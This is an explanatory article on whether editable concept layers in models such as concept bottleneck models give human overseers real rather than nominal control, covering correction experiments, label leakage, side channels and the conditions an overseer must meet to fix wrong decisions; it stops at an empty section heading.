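# Do editable intermediate representations give human overseers real control over model decisions?

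## What can be edited, and what control requires

An AI system that grades X-rays, screens job applications or approves payments often turns an input into a decision in one opaque step. A person who disagrees with the decision can reject it but cannot see or correct the error behind it. Some systems first produce an intermediate representation that people can read, such as a list of findings in an image, a written plan or a chain of reasoning. In many designs, a person can also edit this representation, and the system then recomputes its decision from the edited version.

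An editable layer is attractive for human oversight because a doctor could strike out one mistaken finding and get a better diagnosis without understanding the millions of numbers inside the model. Whether this amounts to control depends on how the model uses the layer, and on whether anybody looks at the case, spots the mistake, knows the right value and enters it before the decision takes effect.

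### A knee X-ray with three findings

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who works with a machine learning model to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis. She might want to know whether the grade would change if she told the model that the image shows no bone spur. She couldn't tell this to a network that predicts the grade directly from pixels. Koh and colleagues therefore built concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which have two parts. The first part predicts concepts, which are named attributes that a person would recognise, such as "bone spur present". The second predicts the grade from the concepts alone.

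The concept encoder g maps the input x, here the image, to a list of concept values, and the label predictor f maps those values to the decision, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Because f never receives the image, the image can affect the decision only through the concept values. An intervention, or edit, replaces some of the values in g(x) and runs f again.

A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder outputs three findings (narrow joint, bone spur and calcification), each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the label predictor adds them up with fixed weights:

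score = −3 + 2(narrow) + 2(spur) + 1(calcification)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of severe disease. For an image in which the encoder finds a narrow joint and a spur but no calcification, the score is −3 + 2 + 2 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. The radiologist sees in the image that the "spur" is an artefact. She sets spur to 0, which lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27. If the clinic treats anything above 0.5 as severe, her edit reverses the decision. The knee model that Koh and colleagues trained is larger, with ten graded findings and a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, but an edit works the same way.

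The effect of an edit depends on the weights and on the other values in the list. With all three findings present, the probability is 0.88, and removing calcification lowers it only to 0.73. A radiologist who deletes a false calcification in this case makes the list of findings more accurate but does not change the decision.

An edit can change the model's output even if it is false. For example, setting spur to 0 lowers the probability whether or not the patient has a spur. So it helps to reserve the word "correction" for an intervention that replaces a wrong value with the true one. In many experiments, a program rather than a person makes the correction by copying the true value from the dataset's labels. This is called an oracle correction.

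An edit also changes only a number inside the model, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling in a knee would not cause arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction because swelling is evidence about the disease. Editing does require the model's values to match the concepts they are named after. If the value labelled "spur" tracks real spurs badly, Koh and colleagues would not expect edits to it to have a meaningful effect.

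People can also alter the input instead of the concept values. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a set of synthetic tests for CBMs, distinguishes "confirmation", in which a user corrects a concept value, from "manipulation", in which a user retouches the image until the encoder's output changes.

### Looser layers

Concept lists are the easiest editable layer to reason about, but the layer can take other forms. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), it is a written caption that a person can edit, and a text classifier makes its decision from that caption. Typed decision models, which software pipelines use to settle questions such as whether an AI agent may take its next action, also have an editable layer. A language model answers fixed questions about the input, and a rule written by the developer maps the answers to an action. Skirzyński and colleagues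 count such a system as a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are the questions.

Researchers can also edit a language model's internal features by turning them up or down. These features are patterns in the model's numerical activity that researchers have matched to a topic or behaviour. Many language models also write out their reasoning before an answer, or a plan before a series of actions, and a user can rewrite either one because both are ordinary text.

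The layers differ in how much of the decision has to go through them. In a CBM, f receives only the concepts. A language model that writes out its reasoning normally also receives the original question, which can affect the answer directly. Koh and colleagues describe the same difficulty in models that use concepts as extra inputs next to the image. They call the direct path from input to decision a side channel, and it prevents anyone from intervening on one concept in isolation. Other models predict concepts only as a by-product, alongside the decision, so editing a concept does not change the decision. A user who sees "bone spur: present" on a screen could not tell from the display which of these designs the model uses.

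### Editing the layer or overriding the answer

People can override a system's decision without editing its intermediate representations. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by the mental effort they take. For example, a plant operator can reject an automatic alert that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. It takes more effort to change a decision, as when a manager cuts the quantity in an automatic reorder. It takes still more to raise the threshold at which the pump's fluctuations count as a defect, for this case only, and let the system decide again. Editing a concept, like changing the threshold, is one of the more demanding interventions.

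*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to draw a related distinction. It defines a "real query" as a point where the machine takes in a person's answer and different answers can lead to different outputs. A person answers no real queries if they can only let the process run or halt it, and exactly one, at the end, if they make the final choice. In the most involved setups, a person answers several and the machine computes further in between. Concept editing roughly fits this last description. Some questions put to a person don't meet the definition. When the toy model detects a narrow joint and a spur, for example, a question about calcification is not a real query, because both answers leave the probability above 0.5.

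An override changes the output more reliably than an edit, because it sets the answer directly, whereas an edit works only if f responds to it. But a person has to know the right answer to override the model, while to make an edit she only needs to judge one of the factors behind that answer. Skirzyński and colleagues designed one of their tests around this situation, using images of two types of fictional robot. Anyone can check the shape of a robot's feet or head but cannot easily tell its type without the model. Editing is most useful for tasks like this. An experienced radiologist who can readily see that a knee is badly diseased gains little from editing, and if the software doesn't let her override the grade, she may start changing correct findings to get the grade she wants.

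### One case or a stream of cases

The radiologist discussed so far wanted help with one knee, but much of the hope for editable layers concerns overseers, who are responsible for catching and correcting a system's wrong decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the overseer's role from the user's with the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologists and emergency doctors who use the tool to diagnose patients work in the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance work in the oversight layer. One person can hold both roles, as when a radiologist overrides a wrong output for her own patient and also reports the pattern behind it.

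A user comes to a case with a question and is already looking at the image, while an overseer is responsible for a stream of decisions, most of them probably right, and has to find the wrong ones before any editing can start. Skirzyński and colleagues similarly distinguish decision support, where an expert makes the final decision in each case, from automation, where the model handles routine cases alone. Automation is meant to save human time, so an overseer who checked every concept in every case would defeat its purpose. Evidence that editing helps a user is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about what it does for an overseer.

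### Real and nominal control

An overseer can hold full authority over every decision in the stream and still change almost none of the wrong ones. Economists met the same problem in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may overrule him. With probability E she learns enough to judge the options, and then she picks the project she prefers. With probability 1 − E she learns nothing, and then she approves whatever he proposes, because picking blind could easily turn out worse. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

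E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where B is the profit from her favourite project, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and α (at most 1) is the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite. Rubber-stamping is the sensible choice for an uninformed superior in this model, and E falls when she has too many matters to look into or too little time for each.

The formula also gives her gain from learning more, which is B(1 − eα) per unit of E. That gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and his proposals suit her better. Applied to AI, this means a more reliable system gives its overseer less reason to check it. The analogy is loose in one respect, since Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, while a concept encoder simply makes errors. But the result depends on who has the information, and that also applies to AI.

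Overseers have real control to the extent that their authority to change decisions turns wrong decisions into right ones. If it rarely does so in practice, their control is nominal. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes a closely related problem, "quasi-automation", in which people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system. In one of his examples, an algorithm picks out air passengers for police officers to search. The officers are in theory free to ignore the algorithm, but in practice they follow it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a different failure, the "pseudo-option", which seems to influence the system but has no effect even when people use it. Examples include a broken stop button and an edit to a by-product concept.

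Real and nominal control can look the same from outside. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) sorts automated decisions by whether a human has meaningful influence on particular cases and whether a human appears to. It uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a human appears to be involved but a machine is actually in control. This would include an overseer with purely nominal control. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

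### Five conditions for fixing a wrong decision

For an edit to put a wrong decision right, five things have to happen:

1. The overseer reviews the case.
2. The overseer notices the error.
3. The overseer enters the right value.
4. The edit fixes the output.
5. All of this happens before the decision takes effect.

The share of wrong decisions that the overseer fixes is the product of five probabilities:

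share fixed = P(reviewed) × P(noticed | reviewed) × P(right value | noticed) × P(output fixed | right value) × P(in time | output fixed)

Each factor covers only decisions that were initially wrong and got through all the earlier steps. The share fixed can never exceed the smallest factor, so even a perfectly responsive model helps little if the overseer opens few of its cases. In an experiment with oracle corrections, a program finds every error it is told to correct, always enters the true value, and has no time limit. The experiment therefore sets the other factors to 1 and measures only the fourth.

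Multiplying the factors is valid only if they describe the same people under the same conditions. An overseer who hurries will review more cases and probably notice fewer errors in each. Combining a review rate from one workplace with a detection rate from a quiet laboratory would give too high a figure.

Safety engineers have long broken human actions down in this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) models what a reactor operator does as detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, plus coordination when several teams take part. A failure in any one of these makes the action fail. The method separately estimates the chance that time runs out by comparing the distributions of time available and time required. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008)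 offers a similar checklist for computer security, from noticing a warning to knowing what to do about it. Cranor adds that people skip and repeat steps. An overseer making edits may also try one value, look at the result and try another, which the five conditions simplify into a single pass.

The list does not include motive as a separate condition, but Sterz and colleagues do. They hold that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer who must file a report after every override may notice an error and let it stand, which counts as a failure of the third condition in the product above. Time pressure can leave an overseer less chance to understand a case and, if the option to overwrite lasts only a split second, remove the power to act on it.

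The share fixed is still only half of the account, because overseers also break decisions that were right. The radiologist might take a real spur for an artefact and turn a correct "severe" into a wrong "not severe". Skirzyński and colleagues measure the benefit of interventions as accuracy after the edits minus accuracy before them. Let w be the share of decisions that were wrong at the start, F the share of those that the overseer fixes, and D the share of the right ones that the overseer's edits spoil. Then

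net benefit = w·F − (1 − w)·D

Editing raises accuracy only if D is smaller than F·w/(1 − w). As a system improves, w falls and so does this ceiling, so edits to a very accurate system can spoil only a tiny fraction of its correct decisions before they lower its accuracy. Accuracy treats all errors alike. A hospital that considers a missed bleed far worse than a false alarm would weight the two errors differently, and might accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for fewer missed bleeds.

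## How much accurate corrections improve predictions

The usual test of concept editing relies on oracle corrections, so it involves no people. It needs a dataset that lists the true concept values for each test image as well as the true answer, and it has four steps:

1. The concept encoder g predicts the concept values for an image.
2. A program overwrites some of these values with the dataset's values, whether or not the predictions were wrong.
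3. The label predictor f runs again on the mixed list and produces a new decision.
4. The researchers do this for every test image, work out the accuracy, and start again with more concepts replaced.

They then plot accuracy against the number of concepts replaced. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write the mixed list in symbols. For a set S of corrected concepts, f receives

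c_i if concept i is in S, and ĉ_i otherwise

where c_i is the dataset's value and ĉ_i is the encoder's prediction. At the left end of the curve S is empty, and the accuracy is that of the unedited model. At the right end S contains every concept, so the encoder's mistakes no longer matter and any remaining errors come from f, the concept list or the labels.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) correct randomly chosen groups of related concepts and average five runs. They summarize each curve by its mean accuracy over all steps, which depends partly on the quality of the concept list. When they replaced 64 of the concepts in a bird dataset with random ones, this mean fell from 54% to 32% for a plain CBM, because the true value of a meaningless concept doesn't help identify a bird. The mean also gives the hundredth correction as much weight as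 the first, although few users would make that many, and Verghese and colleagues expect real corrections to cover only a small part of the list.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues first ran this test, using two datasets. One contains 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients, with severity grades from 0 to 3. The researchers measured the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the true one. They ranked the ten concepts by how much correcting each one alone helped on a separate set of images, then corrected them in that order for every knee. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A standard network without a concept layer had an error of 0.44.

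The other dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as "red wing". Here the program corrected a whole group of related attributes at a time, on the assumption that a person would simply name the wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups. It picked the groups at random, so many were probably irrelevant to identifying the bird. The encoder was also wrong about only 3.4% of the attributes, or roughly four of the 112 in each photograph, so most replacements overwrote a value that was already right. Part of the gain merely offset the CBMs' lower initial accuracy, since before any correction they misidentified between 20% and 24% of the birds, against 17.5% for the standard network.

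### Three ways to train the two parts

How much a model gains from corrections depends on how its two parts were trained to work together. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. Let L_Y be the penalty for a wrong answer y and L_C the penalty for wrong concepts c, summed over all concepts. Each sum below runs over the training images x.

- **Independent:** choose g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
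- **Sequential:** choose g in the same way, then choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)], where λ sets how much concept accuracy counts.

In independent training, f learns from true concept values, while in the other two schemes it learns from the encoder's predictions. This difference matters because a correction replaces a predicted value with a true one.

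In a made-up example, a bone spur adds 2 points to a severity score and nothing else affects it. The encoder outputs 0.7 for every knee with a spur and 0.3 for every knee without one. An independently trained f is trained only on ones and zeros, so it learns score = 2(spur). It returns 1.4 for the encoder's 0.7, which is too low, but returns the correct score of 2 if somebody corrects the value to 1. A sequentially trained f is trained only on 0.7 and 0.3, so it learns score = 5(spur) − 1.5. This gives the correct scores, 2 and 0, without intervention, but if somebody corrects the 0.7 to 1, the score rises from 2 to 3.5.

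The knee results followed this pattern. The independent model had a slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models without corrections (0.435 versus 0.418), but the lowest error of the three once all ten concepts were corrected. When λ was so small that the joint model's concepts matched the real ones poorly, correcting all ten slightly raised its error.

On the bird task, the joint model got 19.9% of its answers wrong before any corrections, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, but the independent model again gained more from corrections. The joint model's f took raw scores instead of probabilities, so the program had to make corrections by choosing an extreme score rather than entering 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the difference. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but it got 22.4% of its answers wrong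 before them.

A buyer who compares models only on their accuracy without corrections could therefore pick the one that corrections help least. How much corrections help also depends on the form of f, not only on the training scheme. When the researchers replaced the small neural network in the knee model's f with a linear formula, corrections helped less, although accuracy without corrections was about the same, and they could not explain why.

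### Gains in 2026

In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even those that usually occur with it. A bird with a black crown, for example, usually has a black throat too. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) uses such links so that correcting one concept also updates related ones. The model keeps a set of typical concept combinations, called latent classes, and gives each one a probability for the image. After a correction, it multiplies the probability of each latent class by the chance of the corrected value within that class, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

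Suppose two latent classes are equally likely. In the first, 90% of birds have a black crown and 90% have a black throat. In the second, both figures are 10%. When a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, the probability of the first class rises to 0.9 and that of the second falls to 0.1. The predicted chance of a black throat rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although the user has not edited that concept.

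On the bird dataset, this model's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 96.9% after five corrections, each to the concept the model was least certain about. With the same number of corrections, a CBM that passes only ones and zeros to f reached 76.8%. An earlier design that also spreads corrections to related concepts reached 87.5%.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 4,751 concepts. They added a fixed boost to the predicted value of every concept that the labels marked as present, and accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The boost fixed 41.1% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. In the net-benefit formula, w = 0.183, F = 0.411 and D = 0.027, which gives a net gain of 5.3 percentage points. On birds, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. Replacing the whole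 layer with the labels, however, cut ImageNet accuracy to 49.4%.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the boosts went to the wrong concepts, while keeping the number of boosts per image the same. Accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds. The gain therefore depends on boosting the right concepts.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* reports larger gains, of 12 to 14 points, from adding one phrase to an image's caption. The test had more room for improvement because it covered only the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each of three datasets. On birds, for example, accuracy in these classes rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, while the model's accuracy over all bird species was already 76.9%.

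### Corrections that give away the answer

The labels weaken the bird results. Crowdworkers without birding expertise labelled the photographs, and they often disagreed, for instance about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". All birds of a species therefore share one list of 112 values, which effectively identifies the species. A program that copies values from this list into the model is giving it the answer it is supposed to predict.

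Eight yes/no answers can in principle tell 200 species apart, since 2⁸ = 256, and the model has already narrowed the possibilities from the photograph. Park prepared the bird data in the same way, so the jump to 96.9% after five corrections is less surprising than it looks.

The shared code can also fail to match the photograph. In some species, males and females look different, or young birds differ from adults. A user who entered what she saw could move the model away from the right species, while the program enters the species' official value and moves the model closer. Koh and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat by not giving the program the values for body parts hidden from view. They still called their bird results optimistic, because they had assumed that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same values.

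The caption test presupposes the answer more directly. The program adds the phrase that ranks highest as evidence for the image's true class, without checking whether the image shows what the phrase describes. Only someone who already knew the class could choose this phrase, and they could simply enter the class instead. Usually, a user can recognise a feature more easily than the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who can recognise black wings more easily than the species. The caption test reverses this situation, as does a procedure in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that works out a typical adjustment for each class and applies the true class's adjustment to every image the model got wrong.

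The ImageNet gain is open to a similar objection. Shi and colleagues labelled each training image with an object detector that searched only for concepts on a list for the image's true class. The test labels appear to come from the same procedure. If they do, a photograph of a goldfish can have positive labels only for concepts on the goldfish list, and every boost favours the right answer.

In a separate analysis in the same paper, deleting all concepts outside the true class's list raised a nearly identical model's accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, without any information about which of the listed concepts the image showed. That increase equals most of the reported gain, which suggests how much class information alone could matter. The shuffled labels cannot show whether the gain comes from information about the class or about the individual image, because shuffling removes both. Swapping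 labels only between images of the same class would be a more informative control.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates corrections only on images that the model misclassified. This is another advantage over a real overseer, who would not know which cases are wrong. The test also cannot show how often the same edits would make a correct decision wrong.

### Designs that avoid the problem

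The objection about species labels does not apply where each case has its own concept values. In the knee data, two knees with the same grade can have different findings, so the findings do not simply encode the grade. But the two are not fully separate, because radiologists use the findings to assign the grade. Also, for patients who never reached a certain grade in either knee, nobody recorded most of the findings, so the researchers set the missing values to zero. For those patients, a "true" value of "no bone spur" is an assumption based on the grade.

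Artificial data allow a cleaner test because the designer decides how concepts relate to answers. In the robot images of Skirzyński and colleagues, each image has its own concept values. Park also used an artificial dataset and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, supplied the concept labels for the photographs. The table gives the accuracy of Park's model before correction and its mean accuracy over the whole correction curve.

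| Dataset | Source of the concept labels | Uncorrected | Mean over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Crowdworkers, then a majority vote per species | 72.4% | 99.3% |
| Artificial data | Generated with the data | 59.2% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 40.0% | 51.0% |

Accurate corrections raise accuracy in every row, so their benefit does not depend on species-level labels. But they remove almost all the errors only on birds. On average, they remove nearly half of the errors on CIFAR-10 and fewer than a fifth on CIFAR-100. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the species code. In particular, CLIP makes mistakes, and a "correction" to a CLIP label may not be what a person looking at the image would enter.

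### A corrector without human limits

Even where the labels are sound, the program never misreads an image, as a person might. Park tested the effect of such errors by flipping each answer with a fixed probability. On birds, mean accuracy over the curve fell from 99.3% to 95.9% when 10% of the answers were wrong, and to 82.3% when 20% were. On CIFAR-10, mean accuracy fell to 67.3% at a 20% error rate, below the 71.5% that the model achieved with no corrections.

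The encoder's accuracy helps explain the CIFAR-10 result. It predicted 86.5% of the concepts correctly, so a user who is wrong a fifth of the time is less reliable than the model she is correcting. Her answers can still help on concepts where the model is close to guessing, but as she corrects more concepts, she increasingly overwrites values that were right. On birds the encoder was even more accurate, at 96%, but the error-prone answers still beat no correction. This is probably because 112 attributes are far more than the model needs to identify a species, so it can often do so even with a fifth of the values flipped.

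Software can make allowance for mistakes. If the user errs with probability ε, and a concept is present with probability p within a latent class, the model can expect the answer "present" with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

instead of p. An answer that clashes with the others then carries less weight. With this adjustment and 20% wrong answers, mean accuracy was 93.7% on birds and 78.5% on CIFAR-10. The method needs a figure for ε, however, and the simulation scatters errors evenly. People probably make more mistakes on blurred or ambiguous images, where the encoder is also most likely to need help.

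User errors do more damage in models trained on bad labels. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports 99.8% accuracy after a program corrected every concept in a model trained on clean labels. Accuracy in that kind of model also held up well when a few corrections were deliberately wrong. In models trained on noisy labels, even slight errors of this kind caused marked further losses in accuracy.

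The program's corrections also take no human time. A person making five corrections for each of the 5,794 bird photographs in Park's test set would have to give about 29,000 answers, which would take roughly 40 hours at five seconds each. People also make kinds of edits that the program doesn't. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), 41.5% of experts' edits were adjustments other than error corrections.

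For these reasons, a correction curve is an optimistic estimate of what a person could achieve by entering the same concepts in the same order. It is not a strict upper limit, because a person can choose which concepts to check, whereas the program in the original bird test chose at random. The person may also judge what an image shows more accurately than the dataset's labels, or know something about the case that is not on the concept list. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist working with their knee model might do better than either alone, since most of the values the program entered came from a single radiologist. They said only careful studies with people could establish this.

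## Why a correct edit can leave a decision wrong or make it worse

An overseer who enters only true values can still leave a wrong decision uncorrected or make a right one wrong. Koh and colleagues saw a mild case when correcting all ten findings slightly raised the error of one of their knee models. Later work has traced such failures to three properties of a model. Leakage means that the concept values carry information about the decision beyond the concepts they are named for. A side channel lets information from the input bypass the named concepts. An incomplete concept set lacks something that the decision depends on, so no edit can supply it. These problems often occur together, because a model with an incomplete concept set can become more accurate by getting the missing information through leakage or a side channel.

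### Hidden information in a concept value

Suppose that a bone spur adds 2 points to a knee's severity and fluid in the joint adds 1, but the concept list includes only the spur. A model trained to predict both the spur and the severity could settle on these values:

| Knee | True severity | Encoder's value for "spur" |
|---|---|---|
| Spur and fluid | 3 | 0.95 |
| Spur only | 2 | 0.65 |
| Fluid only | 1 | 0.35 |
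| Neither | 0 | 0.05 |

If values above 0.5 count as "present", the encoder is right about every spur. The label predictor can be right about every severity too, by learning

severity = (value − 0.05) / 0.3

which recovers the fluid from the exact size of the spur value. Now a radiologist looks at the knee with a spur only and confirms the spur by entering 1. The predicted severity rises from 2, which was right, to 3.2. She entered nothing false, but her edit erased the model's only record of whether the knee contains fluid.

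The label predictor can also come to rely on the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the encoder regularly mistakes a certain dense shadow for a spur, and knees with this shadow are usually badly diseased. A label predictor trained on the encoder's outputs learns to grade these knees as severe, and it is usually right. If the radiologist removes the false spur, the grade drops to mild, because badly diseased knees with no spur listed rarely appeared in the predictor's training data. Training the predictor on true concept values, as in Koh and colleagues' independent scheme, avoids this dependence.

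*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates leakage with photographs of clothing. Its eight concepts are broad categories such as "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a classifier that receives the true concept values can reach only 60% accuracy. A CBM reached 91%, and the paper uses the surplus of 31 percentage points as its measure of leakage. When a program corrected the CBM's concepts, accuracy fell to about 60%, because the corrections replaced values that carried hidden information with values that indicated only the named concepts.

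Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training objective does nothing to prevent this, because it rewards a concept value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In one test, they trained models to recognise an object's shape and left its horizontal position off the concept list. The CBM's internal values removed 28% of the uncertainty about this position, beyond what the true concepts revealed. An ordinary network's values removed 35%, so the bottleneck had blocked little of this information. The CBM's values even held some information about the vertical position, which is irrelevant to the task.

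Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls each concept value towards one fixed number for "present" and another for "absent". At full strength it removed all the information about position, but accuracy on the shape task fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because the listed concepts reveal little about shape. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy on birds from 77.6% to 73.5%, a smaller drop because the list is more informative there. They argue that such a loss shouldn't count against a model, because it shows that the model relies less on undeclared information. A hospital choosing between the two models might still prefer the more accurate one. Galliamov and colleagues also limit how much information the concept values can hold, and in their bird and animal tests accuracy rose steadily as the program corrected more groups of concepts. Models that pass only ones and zeros to the label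 predictor also leak little, but in these tests their accuracy started far lower and rose more slowly over the first few corrections.

Some models, like Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, store concepts as raw scores. When a user marks a concept "present", the software typically sets its score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. For "absent", it uses the 5th. Almudévar and colleagues object that scores often cluster around two peaks, one for each answer. The 95th percentile may be some way from the upper peak, where the typical score for "present" lies, so a user who correctly clicks "present" can enter a score that is unusual even for images in which the concept is present.

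Leakage may also hide concept errors by letting the model reach the right answer anyway. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, masked the relevant body parts in a photograph of a hummingbird. Two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, yet the CBM still named the species correctly. They consider this consistent with leakage, but this is only one photograph, and a model with many attributes might still classify the bird correctly after two errors without any leakage. Either way, an overseer who used wrong concepts to find wrong decisions would have ended up checking a correct one here.

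### Edits that a side channel outweighs

Suppose a knee model uses one concept and a side channel z, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the image and that has no readable meaning:

score = −3 + 1(spur) + 6z

For an image with z = 1 and a false spur, the score is 4 and the probability of severe disease is 0.98. If the radiologist deletes the spur, the score falls to 3 and the probability to 0.95. Her edit is right, but if z is wrong, the patient still gets a wrong grade and she cannot correct it.

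In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in trained models. They cut the bird dataset's list from 112 concepts to 22 and added a side channel. As the program corrected more concepts, accuracy still rose when the side channel had 20 values but hardly moved when it had 500, although the concept values improved about as much in both cases.

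Adding a penalty for wrong answers given after the program has corrected every listed concept restored the effect of edits, even with 500 side-channel values. The design also updates the side channel when someone edits a concept. It estimates how each side-channel value varies with each concept, and for one of each the update is

new side value = old side value + (covariance / variance) × (entered score − predicted score)

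where the covariance is between the side value and the concept score, and the variance is that of the concept score. If the covariance is near zero, the side value stays where it was, and Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

With 20 side-channel values, this model reached 68.2% accuracy before any corrections, compared with 47.9% for a CBM that passes only ones and zeros. After all 22 concepts were corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%, compared with 84.9% for a simple classifier given only the true concepts. The side channel therefore added useful information even after full correction. The absolute figures are optimistic because all birds of a species share the same concept labels in this dataset too.

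Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the side channel more crudely, by switching it off at random during training so that the label predictor cannot depend on it too heavily. They also estimate what fraction of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts. As this fraction approaches zero, edits stop having any effect. Publishing it would help a buyer judge how much edits can change the model's decisions, which the on-screen list of concepts does not show.

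### Robots with a known rule

With real data, it is hard to tell which of these problems a model has, because the full rule linking concepts to answers is unknown. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule themselves, using a formula that assigns each fictional robot to one of two types based on its body parts. A standard "black box" network, which predicts the type directly from the image, is 88% accurate.

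They trained CBMs on several concept lists, then had a program enter true values for the robots whose predicted type was reasonably likely to change. The table gives accuracy over all test robots.

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
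| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |

When the CBM had the right concepts, editing worked as intended. The CBM was less accurate than the black box at first, but more accurate after one correction per robot.

The annotators' list simulates what people would write down after seeing a limited sample. The training robots had only six of the ten types of foot, so the list has a concept for each of those six but none for "pointed" or "flat" feet in general. In the test set, 40% of robots had a type of foot that was missing from the list. Every foot concept is false for these robots, so a user who correctly marks them all as false gives the model no information about whether the feet are pointed. With every concept corrected, the CBM was right about 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. This incompleteness kept the corrected CBM about two points below the black box.

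In the last two rows, entering the true values made the model perform worse. When CLIP supplied the training labels for the annotators' list, correcting every value left the model little better than a coin toss.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's concept values with the answers those values already implied. If the concept detector gave "square head" a value of 0.8, the program entered "present", and it did the same for the other concepts it had selected. No concept changed from present to absent or the reverse, so if accuracy falls, the cause must be the loss of whatever information the exact values contained, not a wrong answer.

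For the CLIP-labelled model, accuracy on the edited robots fell by 11.3 percentage points when the program entered the model's own answers and by 14.7 when it entered the true ones. Most of the damage therefore came from overwriting the model's exact values, which suggests leakage. The rest may reflect cases where CLIP's labels and the true ones disagree. With the list written by a language model, both kinds of edit lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. For the CBM trained on the concepts of the true rule, entering its own answers changed nothing, while entering the true ones raised accuracy on the edited robots by 25.4 points. Entering a model's own answers requires no concept labels, so a buyer could run this test on any set of cases with known outcomes before relying on edits.

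The same pattern appeared in real images. For skin lesions, correcting a CBM trained on clinicians' concept labels raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A CBM trained on automatic labels started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections, and returned to 68.8% after all seven. On 25 bird species, full correction raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of one trained on automatic labels from 84.8% to 44.5%. Up to ten corrections lowered the latter's accuracy by only 1.5 points. The bird results come from a single training run.

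### Accuracy where the model needs help

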